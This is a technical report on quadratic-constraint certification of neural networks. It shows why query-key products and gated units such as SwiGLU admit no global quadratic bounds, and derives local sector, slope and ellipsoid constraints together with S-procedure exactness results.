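# Quadratic constraints for query-key products and gated units in neural networks

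## Why do query-key products and gated units have no global quadratic bound?

A certificate for a neural network is a proof that the network behaves in a stated way on every input from some set. A typical certificate for an image classifier proves that the label stays the same if no pixel of a given picture changes by more than ε. The set of altered pictures is infinite, so testing cannot prove this, and computing the exact set of outputs is very hard. Certification methods therefore enclose the true outputs in a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no wrong label, neither does the true set, and the proof succeeds. Otherwise the proof fails, though the network may still behave as stated. The gap is the distance between the certified bound and the true worst case, and a certificate with a large gap is called conservative.

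Quadratic constraints are one way to build the enclosure. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, worked the method out for ordinary feed-forward networks. They took the tool from robust control, the branch of engineering that proves stability for systems with uncertain or nonlinear parts. The idea is to delete each nonlinear operation and keep only a quadratic inequality that its input and output always satisfy. Anything provable for all signals that obey the inequalities is then true of the network, because the network's own signals are among them. Formally, stack the input, the output and the constant 1 into a single column vector $\xi(x) = (x, \phi(x), 1)$. The operation $\phi$ satisfies the quadratic constraint defined by a symmetric matrix $Q$ if

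$$\xi(x)^{\top} Q\,\xi(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The constraint is global because the inequality must hold for every $x$, however large. Once each operation has such an inequality, certifying the safety property means showing that these inequalities imply one more quadratic inequality, which expresses that property. It is enough to find nonnegative multiples of the known inequalities that add up to the desired one, a technique called the S-procedure. Finding the multiples is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem with a linear objective in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never negative. Solvers find the global optimum of such programs.

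Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply one varying signal by another in their attention layers and usually in their feed-forward layers too. No useful quadratic inequality can replace such a product unless the signals stay within known bounds.

### Sector and slope bounds, with ReLU as the working case

A sector bound keeps an operation's output between two fixed multiples of its input. For a scalar function $\varphi$ and the multiples $\alpha \le \beta$ it reads

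$$(\varphi(x) - \alpha x)(\varphi(x) - \beta x) \le 0,$$

so the graph of $\varphi$ lies between the lines $y = \alpha x$ and $y = \beta x$. A slope bound applies the same inequality to differences: for any two inputs, the change in output lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ times the change in input. Sector bounds control how large an output can get, whereas slope bounds control how fast it can change.

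The ReLU activation, $y = \max(0, x)$, has both bounds, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Since $y$ is always either 0 or $x$, the sector inequality $y(y - x) \le 0$ holds with equality. Fazlyab and colleagues combine this equality with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$ to describe the function exactly.

A network with a single ReLU is enough to show a certificate at work. Let $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$ for fixed weights $u$ and $v$, and suppose the goal is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in input. Write $\Delta x$ for a difference between two inputs and $\Delta y$ for the resulting difference after the ReLU. The slope bound is $\Delta y\,(u\Delta x - \Delta y) \ge 0$. The certificate needs a $\rho$ and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ for which

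$$v^2\Delta y^2 - \rho\,\Delta x^2 + 2\lambda\,\Delta y\,(u\Delta x - \Delta y) \le 0$$

for all real $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, whether or not a ReLU could produce them. With $\lambda = v^2$ and $\rho = u^2v^2$ the left side collapses to $-v^2(u\Delta x - \Delta y)^2$, which is never positive. The multiplier term is never negative, so dropping it leaves $v^2\Delta y^2 \le u^2v^2\Delta x^2$, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $|uv|$. Here that happens to be the exact answer.

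Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this calculation into a semidefinite program for whole networks, which they named LipSDP. For one hidden layer of ReLUs between weight matrices $W^0$ and $W^1$, the program minimizes $\rho$ subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top} T \\ T W^0 & -2T + W^{1\top}W^1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

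where the diagonal matrix $T$ holds one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still ranks LipSDP as the least conservative method with a polynomial-time guarantee, though one that scales badly to deep and wide networks.

LipSDP assumes that activation functions satisfy a slope bound. The bound holds for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, which each take one number, but fails for an operation that multiplies two varying numbers. Fazlyab and colleagues had functions of one number in mind when they wrote in 2019 that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy the bound.

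### The score and the gated unit

The best-known such operation is the attention score. In the transformer that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, each position in a text produces a query vector and a key vector by multiplying its current representation by learned matrices. For two positions with representations $x$ and $z$, the score is

$$s = \frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad q = W_Q x, \quad k = W_K z,$$

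where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax then turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of a further set of vectors, the values. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for training. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish. With their $d_k$ of 64 the scaling divides every score by 8. A fixed divisor does not alter the structure, however: $s$ remains a sum of products of two signals that both depend on the input.

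A gated unit does something similar inside the feed-forward layer. It multiplies one signal by a nonlinear function of another, so that the second signal (the gate) controls how much of the first gets through. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the device from the LSTM, a recurrent network of 1997, through the gated linear unit of 2017 to the variants now in use. The most common variant is SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Each hidden unit computes

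$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ two different linear functions of the layer's input. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

Shazeer's measurements suggest that the multiplication, which makes certification harder, is also important to the benefit of gated units. He trained models of equal size for 524,288 steps and compared their log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The ReLU baseline reached 1.677 and SwiGLU reached 1.636. A "bilinear" layer, which drops the activation function and multiplies $a$ by $b$, reached 1.648, so the product alone gave most of the improvement.

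### A global constraint on a product excludes nothing

Let $x$ and $y$ be real numbers with product $w = xy$. A quadratic inequality in $(x, y, w)$ holds for all $x$ and $y$ only if it holds for every triple of real numbers, including those where $w \neq xy$. The short proof is this report's own.

Leave the constant coordinate out for now. Any quadratic form in the three variables can then be written as

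$$p(x,y,w) = A(x,y) + 2w\,\ell(x,y) + c\,w^2,$$

where $A$ is a quadratic form in $x$ and $y$, $\ell$ is linear in them and $c$ is a number. Suppose $p(x, y, xy) \ge 0$ for all $x$ and $y$. Pick a pair with $xy \ne 0$ and multiply both members by $t$. The product grows by $t^2$, so the supposed inequality becomes

$$t^2 A + 2t^3 w\,\ell + t^4 c\,w^2 \ge 0.$$

Dividing by $t^2$ leaves $A + 2(w\ell)\,t + (cw^2)\,t^2 \ge 0$. This holds for every nonzero $t$, and by continuity at $t = 0$ as well. A quadratic in $t$ that never goes negative has nonnegative first and last coefficients and a discriminant that is not positive. Hence $A \ge 0$, $c \ge 0$ and $w^2\ell^2 \le c\,w^2 A$. The factor $w^2$ cancels:

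$$\ell(x,y)^2 \le c\,A(x,y).$$

Continuity extends this to pairs with $xy = 0$. If we replace the product with an arbitrary number $w'$, we get $A + 2\ell w' + c\,w'^2$, a quadratic in $w'$. The conditions just found are exactly those that make it nonnegative for every $w'$. (If $c = 0$, then $\ell = 0$ and only $A$ is left.) So $p(x, y, w') \ge 0$ for every $w'$, and the matrix of $p$ is positive semidefinite, which makes the constraint redundant in a semidefinite program. For $x = y = 1$, for example, $w' = 1{,}000{,}000$ satisfies it, as does the correct value of 1.

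The same argument applies to the score. Scaling $q$ and $k$ by $t$ scales $s$ by $t^2$, and continuity extends the result to the pairs with $q^\top k = 0$, which again form a thin set.

For slope bounds the conclusion comes even faster. Let $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ be two input pairs, with differences $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ and midpoints $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Then

$$x_1y_1 - x_2y_2 = \bar y\,\Delta x + \bar x\,\Delta y.$$

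The midpoints can take any values, so unless $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are both zero, they can be chosen to make the right side equal any number. A quadratic inequality on the differences must therefore hold for every value of $\Delta w$, which makes it vacuous.

In networks with many products, those that share factors do satisfy nontrivial global quadratic equalities. For example, $x\cdot(yz) = y\cdot(xz)$ is quadratic in the inputs and products taken together. These equalities can sharpen a proof that already has a bound, but they cannot supply the bound. Scaling all the inputs by $t$ still scales every product by $t^2$, so as $t$ grows, any nonzero product eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the inputs.

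### What the constant coordinate changes

The definition in Fazlyab and colleagues includes the constant 1 next to $x$ and $\phi(x)$, and they point out that the usual definition in robust control omits it. For products the difference is large. With a 1 available, the equation

$$w\cdot 1 - x\cdot y = 0$$

is itself quadratic in $(x, y, w, 1)$, holds everywhere, and describes the product exactly. The familiar inequality $xy \le (x^2 + y^2)/2$ also becomes expressible, because its left side is $w\cdot 1$. Lifting methods, which replace each product by a new variable, depend on equalities of this type.

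Lipschitz proofs work with differences between two runs of the network, where the constant cancels ($1 - 1 = 0$), so they cannot use constraints with a constant term. The LipSDP matrix above therefore has no row for the constant. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) likewise defines both the Lipschitz property and the stability of a neural-network controller around an equilibrium using quadratic forms in differences alone.

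A gain proof bounds the size of an output by a multiple of the size of the input, say $w^2 \le \rho(x^2 + y^2)$. Nothing forbids adding a constant coordinate here, but it does not help. Let $\mu$ be the multiplier on the exact equality. The proof then requires the form

$$\rho(x^2 + y^2) - w^2 - \mu(w\cdot 1 - xy)$$

to be positive semidefinite in $(x, y, w, 1)$. Its matrix has a zero in the diagonal position that belongs to the constant. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros along that whole row and column, so the entry $-\mu/2$ that couples $w$ to 1 must vanish, and the equality drops out. To keep it, some other constraint has to contribute a positive constant. An inequality such as $\varepsilon^2 - x^2 \ge 0$ does so, and that is a restriction on the size of the signal.

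### Which gates keep a bound

A gated unit is a less extreme case than a bare product because the gate function may flatten one of the factors. The partial derivatives show how much of a bound remains, which depends on the factor that the gate flattens.

| Unit | Derivative in $a$ | Derivative in $b$ | Sector bound in $b$ | Slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a\cdot b$ (bilinear) | $b$ | $a$ | none | none |
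| $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b$ (SwiGLU) | $\mathrm{SiLU}'(a)\,b$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ | none | none |
| $\sigma(a)\cdot b$ (GLU) | $\sigma'(a)\,b$ | $\sigma(a)$ | $[0,1]$ | none |
| $\sigma(a)\cdot\tanh(b)$ (LSTM) | $\sigma'(a)\tanh(b)$ | $\sigma(a)(1-\tanh^2 b)$ | $[0,1]$ | yes |

SwiGLU fails on both counts. For large positive $a$ the SiLU is almost equal to $a$, so the unit behaves like the product $ab$. With $a = b = 10$ the output is about 100, and with $a = b = 100$ it is about 10,000. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes out the Jacobian of a full layer, in which the derivative along each branch has the other branch's signal as a factor. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) concludes that the Jacobian therefore grows linearly with the norm of the input. However, SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so the output $w$ satisfies the one-sided inequality $wb \ge -0.28\,b^2$.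 This constraint holds globally and, unlike those available for a bare product, rules out some combinations of inputs and output. But it puts no upper bound on $wb$, so it cannot limit how large the output gets.

The original GLU replaces SiLU with the sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1. Its output therefore lies between 0 and $b$, a global sector bound that a semidefinite program can use directly. But the output has no global slope bound, because $b$ is unbounded. The sigmoid is steepest at $a = 0$, where its slope is 1/4 and the output changes at a rate of $b/4$ with respect to $a$. With $b = 1000$, moving $a$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by about 231.

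Squashing both factors restores everything. For $\sigma(a)\tanh(b)$ the derivative in $a$ stays below 1/4 in magnitude and the derivative in $b$ stays between 0 and 1. A slightly closer look gives more: writing $g = \sigma(a)$ and $u = \tanh^2 b$, the squared length of the gradient is

$$g^2\left[(1-g)^2u + (1-u)^2\right].$$

The bracket is convex in $u$, so its maximum is at $u = 0$ or $u = 1$, where it is at most 1. The unit is therefore 1-Lipschitz in $(a, b)$ jointly. This bound covers the products of a sigmoid and a tanh in an LSTM. It does not cover the forget gate, which multiplies the stored cell state by a sigmoid, because the cell state is not squashed first. That product belongs in the GLU row.

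*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests whether SwiGLU needs its unbounded gate by replacing it with one that stays bounded for large positive inputs, at the same parameter count. For certification, this replacement would give a sector bound in $b$, but the slope would still be unbounded as long as the other factor remains linear.

### Dot-product attention is not Lipschitz

Applying a softmax to the query-key score does not make attention Lipschitz, even though the softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that dot-product multi-head self-attention is not Lipschitz in any $p$-norm, for $p$ from 1 to infinity, so long as the weight matrices are not zero.

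The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the tokens be $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and let the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ be $a\,x_i x_j$, with $a \neq 0$ collecting the weights. Output $i$ is the average of all the tokens under the softmax weights for row $i$. Now set $x_i = 0$. Every score in row $i$ is zero, the weights are all $1/N$, and the output is the plain mean. Differentiating output $i$ with respect to $x_i$ at this point gives

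$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the derivative. With three tokens $0$, $R$ and $-R$ and $a = 1$, the derivative equals $2R^2/3 + 1/3$, which is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. One factor of $R$ comes from the key, which sets how fast the score changes with the query. The other comes from the value, which sets how much the output changes when weight shifts between tokens. Kim and colleagues also found that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not fix the problem.

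Like $\sigma(a)\cdot b$, attention thus has controlled output size but not controlled sensitivity. Its output is an average of value vectors, so it can never be longer than the longest of them. For a transformer layer without its normalization steps, *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) assigns attention a growth exponent of 1 and a sensitivity exponent of 2, and the gated feed-forward block (SwiGLU) a growth exponent of 2 and a sensitivity exponent of 1. The derivative in the three-token example grows quadratically, which agrees with attention's sensitivity exponent.

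Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement that scores tokens by the distance between query and key, and proved it Lipschitz when the two share one weight matrix. This is an option when designing a new network but doesn't help certify an existing one. They also noted that dot-product attention, like any continuously differentiable function, is Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs, with a constant that depends on the input range. *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes that the Jacobian norm of SwiGLU is likewise bounded on every compact subset, though unbounded on the whole space. Luo and colleagues list three explicit local bounds for attention, each of which contains the square of the input norm or of the radius of the set.

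Control engineers have also replaced global constraints with local ones. *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints* (2020) studies a model of fluid flow with a quadratic nonlinearity. Above a Reynolds number of 20, the model is not globally stable, and the paper's stability proof uses local constraints that hold only on a ball $\|x\| \le R$. The ball for which the proof succeeds shrinks as the Reynolds number rises.

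## Which quadratic constraints does a product satisfy on a bounded set?

The ball in the fluid-flow proof confines every signal at once. A product gains a sector bound from much less, because it is enough to confine one of its two factors. Let $w = xy$, let $y$ lie in the interval $[l, u]$, and let $x$ be any real number. Then

$$(w - lx)(ux - w) = x^2(y - l)(u - y) \ge 0.$$

To check the equality, substitute $xy$ for $w$ and take $x$ out of each bracket. The right side is a square times two numbers that are nonnegative on the interval. So $w$ always lies between $lx$ and $ux$. Multiplied out, this local sector constraint reads $-lu\,x^2 + (l+u)\,xw - w^2 \ge 0$. It has no constant term, so it can go straight into a gain proof, where the exact equation $w\cdot 1 = xy$ dropped out. If the interval has centre $c$ and half-width $\varepsilon$, the same constraint becomes

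$$(w - cx)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 x^2.$$

If $y$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the product $w = xy$ differs from $x$ by at most $0.1|x|$. As the interval for $y$ narrows, the product becomes closer to multiplication of $x$ by a constant.

The constraint exactly describes the possible pairs $(x, w)$, because if a pair with $x \neq 0$ satisfies it, then $y = w/x$ lies in the interval and produces that pair. But the constraint does not depend on which $y$ occurred. With $y \in [-1, 1]$, $x = 2$ and $y = 0$, it allows every $w$ from −2 to 2, although the product is 0. If $|x| \le X$, the constraint with $x$ and $y$ swapped, $w^2 \le X^2y^2$, also holds, so a certificate can use both. The second constraint forces $w = 0$ at this point.

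### Bounding a difference takes both factors

A slope bound is more demanding because it requires both factors to be bounded. The change in a product is again $\Delta w = \bar y\,\Delta x + \bar x\,\Delta y$, where $(\bar x, \bar y)$ is the midpoint of the two input pairs, and a bound on $y$ controls only the first term. The second term can still grow with $x$, so the original GLU has no slope bound even though its gate is bounded.

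Now let $|x| \le X$ and $|y| \le Y$. An interval contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so $|\bar x| \le X$ and $|\bar y| \le Y$ as well. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\Delta w^2 \le (X^2 + Y^2)(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2).$$

No smaller constant works, because the gradient of $xy$ is $(y, x)$ and its length at the corner $(X, Y)$ is $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2}$. In a larger network it can pay to keep the two terms apart. For every $t > 0$,

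$$\Delta w^2 \le (1 + t)\,Y^2\Delta x^2 + (1 + 1/t)\,X^2\Delta y^2,$$

and the solver can choose $t$ to suit whichever factor matters more to the rest of the proof. The previous inequality is the case $t = X^2/Y^2$.

Boxes centred away from zero allow a sharper version. Around a point $(x_0, y_0)$ with half-width $\varepsilon$ in both directions, the identity becomes

$$\Delta w - (y_0\,\Delta x + x_0\,\Delta y) = (\bar y - y_0)\,\Delta x + (\bar x - x_0)\,\Delta y.$$

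The bracket on the left is linear, so it needs no constraint. The right side is at most $\sqrt 2\,\varepsilon$ times the length of $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$. At $x_0 = y_0 = 10$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the linear part has slopes of 10 and the uncertain remainder has a slope of at most 0.142.

### Quadratic forms on an ellipsoid

We need a more general statement because a score is a sum of products and bounding sets are often balls or ellipsoids instead of boxes. Let $\varphi(x) = x^\top Qx$ with $Q$ symmetric, and let $x$ satisfy $x^\top Ex \le \alpha^2$ for a positive definite $E$. The product $x_1x_2$ is the case where $Q$ has diagonal entries of 0 and off-diagonal entries of ½.

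Kalur, Mushtaq and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Regions of Attraction for Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints*, bounded the whole form in one step. Set $v = E^{1/2}x$ and $\hat Q = E^{-1/2}QE^{-1/2}$, so that $\varphi = v^\top\hat Qv$ is the inner product of $v$ and $\hat Qv$. By Cauchy–Schwarz its square is at most $\|v\|^2\,\|\hat Qv\|^2$. The first factor equals $x^\top Ex$, which is at most $\alpha^2$, and the second equals $x^\top QE^{-1}Qx$. Hence

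$$\varphi(x)^2 \le \alpha^2\,x^\top QE^{-1}Q\,x.$$

Apart from points where both sides are zero, equality holds only if $x$ lies on the surface of the ellipsoid and $v$ is parallel to $\hat Qv$, so $v$ must be an eigenvector of $\hat Q$.

Liao, Hemati and Seiler (2022), in *Quadratic Constraints for Local Stability Analysis of Quadratic Systems*, worked out what this means for $x_1x_2$ on the unit disc. There $QE^{-1}Q$ is a quarter of the identity, and the constraint reads

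$$0.25\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) \ge \varphi^2.$$

On the unit circle both sides equal 0.25 at the four points where $|x_1| = |x_2|$. At $(1, 0)$ the product is zero, yet the constraint permits anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A different ellipsoid would not help. A form that takes both signs vanishes along some directions with $Qx \neq 0$, and there the bound stays positive. Liao and colleagues call these directions valleys and add two constraints that close them:

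$$x_1^2 \ge \varphi^2, \qquad x_2^2 \ge \varphi^2.$$

These are local sector constraints, since each coordinate has absolute value at most 1 on the disc. *Regional Stability Analysis of Transitional Fluid Flows* (Toso, Drummond and Duncan, 2021) had already used this pair of constraints for one product in a model of shear flow.

The gain is easy to compute on the unit circle, at an angle θ from the $x_1$ axis:

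| θ | True size of $x_1x_2$ | Permitted by Cauchy–Schwarz | Permitted with the valley constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.259 |
| 30° | 0.433 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With all three constraints, the overshoot on the circle is at most about 15%, at 30°. It is larger inside the disc. Because the constraints have no constant term, the values they permit shrink in proportion to the distance from the centre, whereas the product shrinks with the square of that distance. At a radius of 0.1 and an angle of 45°, the product is 0.005 and the constraints permit 0.05.

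The valley constraints extend to any $Q$ with one positive eigenvalue $\lambda_p$, one negative eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ and no others apart from zero. With unit eigenvectors $v_p$ and $v_n$, the form is a difference of two squares and therefore factors:

$$\varphi = (c_1^\top x)(c_2^\top x), \qquad c_{1,2} = \sqrt{\lambda_p}\,v_p \pm \sqrt{|\lambda_n|}\,v_n.$$

On the ellipsoid the largest value of $(c_1^\top x)^2$ is $\alpha^2c_1^\top E^{-1}c_1$. Bounding the first factor by this value gives

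$$\varphi^2 \le \alpha^2\,(c_1^\top E^{-1}c_1)\,(c_2^\top x)^2,$$

and exchanging $c_1$ and $c_2$ gives the second constraint. In a two-state stability problem whose only nonlinearity is $x_1x_2$, adding this pair raised the certified radius from 2.74 to 3.52, against about 4.95 in simulation.

With two positive eigenvalues and one negative, one square is left over, and $\varphi = (c_1^\top x)(c_2^\top x) + (c_3^\top x)^2$. Squaring this and collecting terms gives

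$$\varphi^2 = (c_1^\top x)^2(c_2^\top x)^2 + \big[x^\top(2Q - c_3c_3^\top)x\big]\,(c_3^\top x)^2.$$

Liao and colleagues bound the first term as before and replace the square bracket by its maximum on the ellipsoid, $\alpha^2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $E^{-1/2}(2Q - c_3c_3^\top)E^{-1/2}$. The result is

$$\varphi^2 \le \alpha^2\big[(c_1^\top E^{-1}c_1)(c_2^\top x)^2 + \gamma\,(c_3^\top x)^2\big].$$

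There are four such constraints, because $c_3$ can come from either positive eigenvalue and $c_1$ and $c_2$ can be swapped. (If two eigenvalues are negative, the same argument applies to $-Q$.) The repair is less complete than for rank two because, in three dimensions, each constraint is tight along one line, while the zero set of $\varphi$ is a cone made up of infinitely many lines.

A further constraint links two products whose factors overlap, as happens when one query meets two keys. Suppose $w_pw_q = x_i^2x_jx_k$ with $j \neq k$. Expanding $(x_j \pm x_k)^2$ shows that

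$$-x_i^2(x_j - x_k)^2 \le 2w_pw_q \le x_i^2(x_j + x_k)^2.$$

The outer expressions have degree four. To make them quadratic, we can replace $x_i^2$ by its maximum on the ellipsoid, or keep $x_i^2$ and replace the other square by its maximum. Two inequalities with two choices each give four cross-product constraints. For instance, if $x_j = -x_k$, the right-hand inequality gives $w_pw_q \le 0$, so the products of two opposite keys with the same query cannot both be positive or both be negative. Toso and colleagues introduced the idea for bounds on individual coordinates, and Liao and colleagues adapted it to ellipsoids.

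### What the S-procedure proves and what it misses

A certificate has to combine such constraints. Suppose the goal is $f(x) \ge 0$ at every point where $g_1(x) \ge 0, \dots, g_m(x) \ge 0$, with all the functions quadratic. Write each one as a quadratic form in the vector $(1, x)$, with matrices $F$ and $G_1, \dots, G_m$. Then search for multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$F - \lambda_1G_1 - \dots - \lambda_mG_m \succeq 0.$$

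If this semidefinite program has a solution, $f(x) \ge \lambda_1g_1(x) + \dots + \lambda_mg_m(x)$ holds for every $x$, so $f$ is nonnegative wherever all the $g_i$ are. To show that $xy \le 1$ when $|x|$ and $|y|$ are at most 1, multipliers of ½ are enough:

$$1 - xy = \tfrac12(1 - x^2) + \tfrac12(1 - y^2) + \tfrac12(x - y)^2.$$

A failed search is harder to interpret, because the inequality may be false, or it may be true but the method may be unable to prove it. With a single constraint $g \ge 0$, the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971, rules out the second possibility if $g(\bar x) > 0$ at some point $\bar x$. Under this condition, $f \ge 0$ follows from $g \ge 0$ exactly when some $\lambda \ge 0$ makes $f - \lambda g$ nonnegative everywhere. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives three proofs.

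Yakubovich's own proof is geometric. When $f$ and $g$ have no linear or constant terms, the points $(f(x), g(x))$ form a convex set in the plane, even if neither function is convex, by an older theorem of Dines. If $g \ge 0$ implies $f \ge 0$, this set contains no point with $f < 0$ and $g \ge 0$. A line through the origin then separates the set from that quadrant, so $af(x) - bg(x) \ge 0$ for all $x$, with $a, b \ge 0$ not both zero. The inequality would fail at $\bar x$ if $a$ were zero, so $a$ is positive and $\lambda = b/a$ is the multiplier. An extra coordinate for the constant extends the argument to general quadratics.

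The result can fail without the regularity condition. Let $g(x) = -x^2$ and $f(x) = x$. Then $g(x) \ge 0$ only at $x = 0$, where $f(x) = 0$, so $g(x) \ge 0$ implies $f(x) \ge 0$. But no multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ works, because $x + \lambda x^2$ is negative for small negative $x$. Any ball or interval of positive half-width meets the condition, since the quadratic that defines it is positive at its centre.

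If the query and key together range over a single ball or ellipsoid, the S-procedure finds the exact maximum of their attention score. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) states that the S-procedure is exact for any quadratic objective over one ball.

Separate bounds on two factors already make two constraints, and then the method can lose. Let $q$ lie in $[-2, 0]$ and $k$ in $[0, 2]$, so that $qk$ is never positive. As quadratics, the intervals read $-q(q + 2) \ge 0$ and $k(2 - k) \ge 0$. Multipliers of ½ prove that $qk \le 0.5$, because

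$$0.5 - qk = \tfrac12\big[-q(q+2)\big] + \tfrac12\,k(2-k) + \tfrac12(q - k + 1)^2.$$

No other multipliers give a bound below 0.5. The points $(0.366, 1.366)$ and $(-1.366, -0.366)$ both lie outside the box and have a product of 0.5, and each constraint function averages to zero over them. An S-procedure proof of $qk \le \gamma$ is an inequality that holds at every point in the plane, so it also holds when averaged over these two points. The constraint terms then vanish, which leaves $\gamma \ge 0.5$.

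The proof does not use the fact that $-q \ge 0$ and $k \ge 0$ hold together. Multiplying these two inequalities gives $-qk \ge 0$, and the planes of the McCormick relaxation come from products of this sort. Pólik and Terlaky give a similar example. The constraints $u^2 \ge 1$, $v^2 \ge 1$, $u \ge 0$ and $v \ge 0$ together imply $uv \ge 1$, but no nonnegative combination of the four proves it. They call an extension of the S-lemma to three or more constraints "practically hopeless". For two constraints, they list special cases where an extension works. One case requires at least three variables, no linear or constant terms, a point where both constraints hold strictly, and a positive definite combination of the three matrices.

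A query and a key in separate balls around zero also cause no loss. Let $\|q\| \le r$ and $\|k\| \le \rho$, and let $M$ be a matrix whose largest singular value is $\|M\|$. Multipliers of $\|M\|\rho/2r$ and $\|M\|r/2\rho$ prove that $q^\top Mk \le \|M\|\,r\rho$, and the leading singular vectors attain this value. Ataei uses the bound for perturbations. If two tokens move by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ from nominal values $\bar z_i$ and $\bar z_j$, their score is

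$$\bar z_i^\top M\bar z_j + \delta_i^\top M\bar z_j + \bar z_i^\top M\delta_j + \delta_i^\top M\delta_j.$$

Only the last term multiplies two varying signals, so it vanishes when the query is fixed. For perturbations of size $\rho$, it is at most $\|M\|\rho^2$, whereas the linear terms are of order $\rho$. The exactness applies to this last term on its own. Adding the linear terms can reintroduce the loss, as in the example with $[-2, 0]$ and $[0, 2]$, where the product is a centred product plus linear terms.

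### One factor as a bounded parameter

Robust control has another way to read a product. Write it as $w = \Delta(y)\,x$, a matrix acting on $x$, then ignore how the matrix depends on the signals and keep only the set in which it must lie. For a score, the matrix is the row $q^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ acting on the key. If $\|q\| \le r$, the norm bound on this row gives

$$s^2 \le \frac{r^2}{d_k}\,\|k\|^2,$$

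which is the symmetric local sector constraint with a vector in place of the bounded factor.

Norm bounds are attractive because they need very few multipliers. Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati (2025), in *Local Stability and Stabilization of Quadratic-Bilinear Systems using Petersen's Lemma*, use a result for matrix inequalities of the form $G + M\Delta N + N^\top\Delta^\top M^\top \prec 0$. Petersen's lemma states that the inequality holds for every $\Delta$ of norm at most 1 if and only if a single number $\tau > 0$ satisfies

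$$G + \tau MM^\top + \tfrac1\tau N^\top N \prec 0.$$

An infinite family of conditions reduces to a search over one scalar. The resulting conditions grow only quadratically with the number of states, so the method can handle systems with hundreds of states. The "if and only if" applies to arbitrary matrices $\Delta$, but the products in such a system generate only matrices with the same state vector in every block. For these products, the condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

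Strässer, Berberich and Allgöwer (2023), in *Control of bilinear systems using gain-scheduling*, keep that structure. They consider all the products of a bounded vector $z$ with the entries of another vector $u$, stacked as $w = (w_1, \dots, w_m)$ with $w_i = u_iz$. If $\|z\| \le r$, then every positive semidefinite matrix $\Lambda$ gives a valid constraint:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Lambda_{ij}\,(r^2u_iu_j - w_i^\top w_j) \ge 0.$$

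Substituting $w_i = u_iz$ turns the left side into $(u^\top\Lambda u)(r^2 - \|z\|^2)$, which is nonnegative. Setting $\Lambda$ to the identity matrix recovers the plain norm bound. This is a full-block multiplier because the off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are also free. Strässer and colleagues prove that a matrix $\Delta$ satisfies the constraints for all $\Lambda$ only if it has the repeated form, with a single $z$ from the permitted set. The proof covers ellipsoids with any centre.

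Suppose the set is a ball of radius $r$ and $u$ is nonzero. Let $W$ be the matrix with columns $w_1, \dots, w_m$. The constraints hold for all $\Lambda$ exactly when $W^\top W \preceq r^2uu^\top$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, then $\|Wv\|^2 \le r^2(u^\top v)^2 = 0$. So $W$ sends every vector perpendicular to $u$ to zero, which means $W = zu^\top$ for some vector $z$. Substituting this into the matrix inequality gives $\|z\| \le r$.

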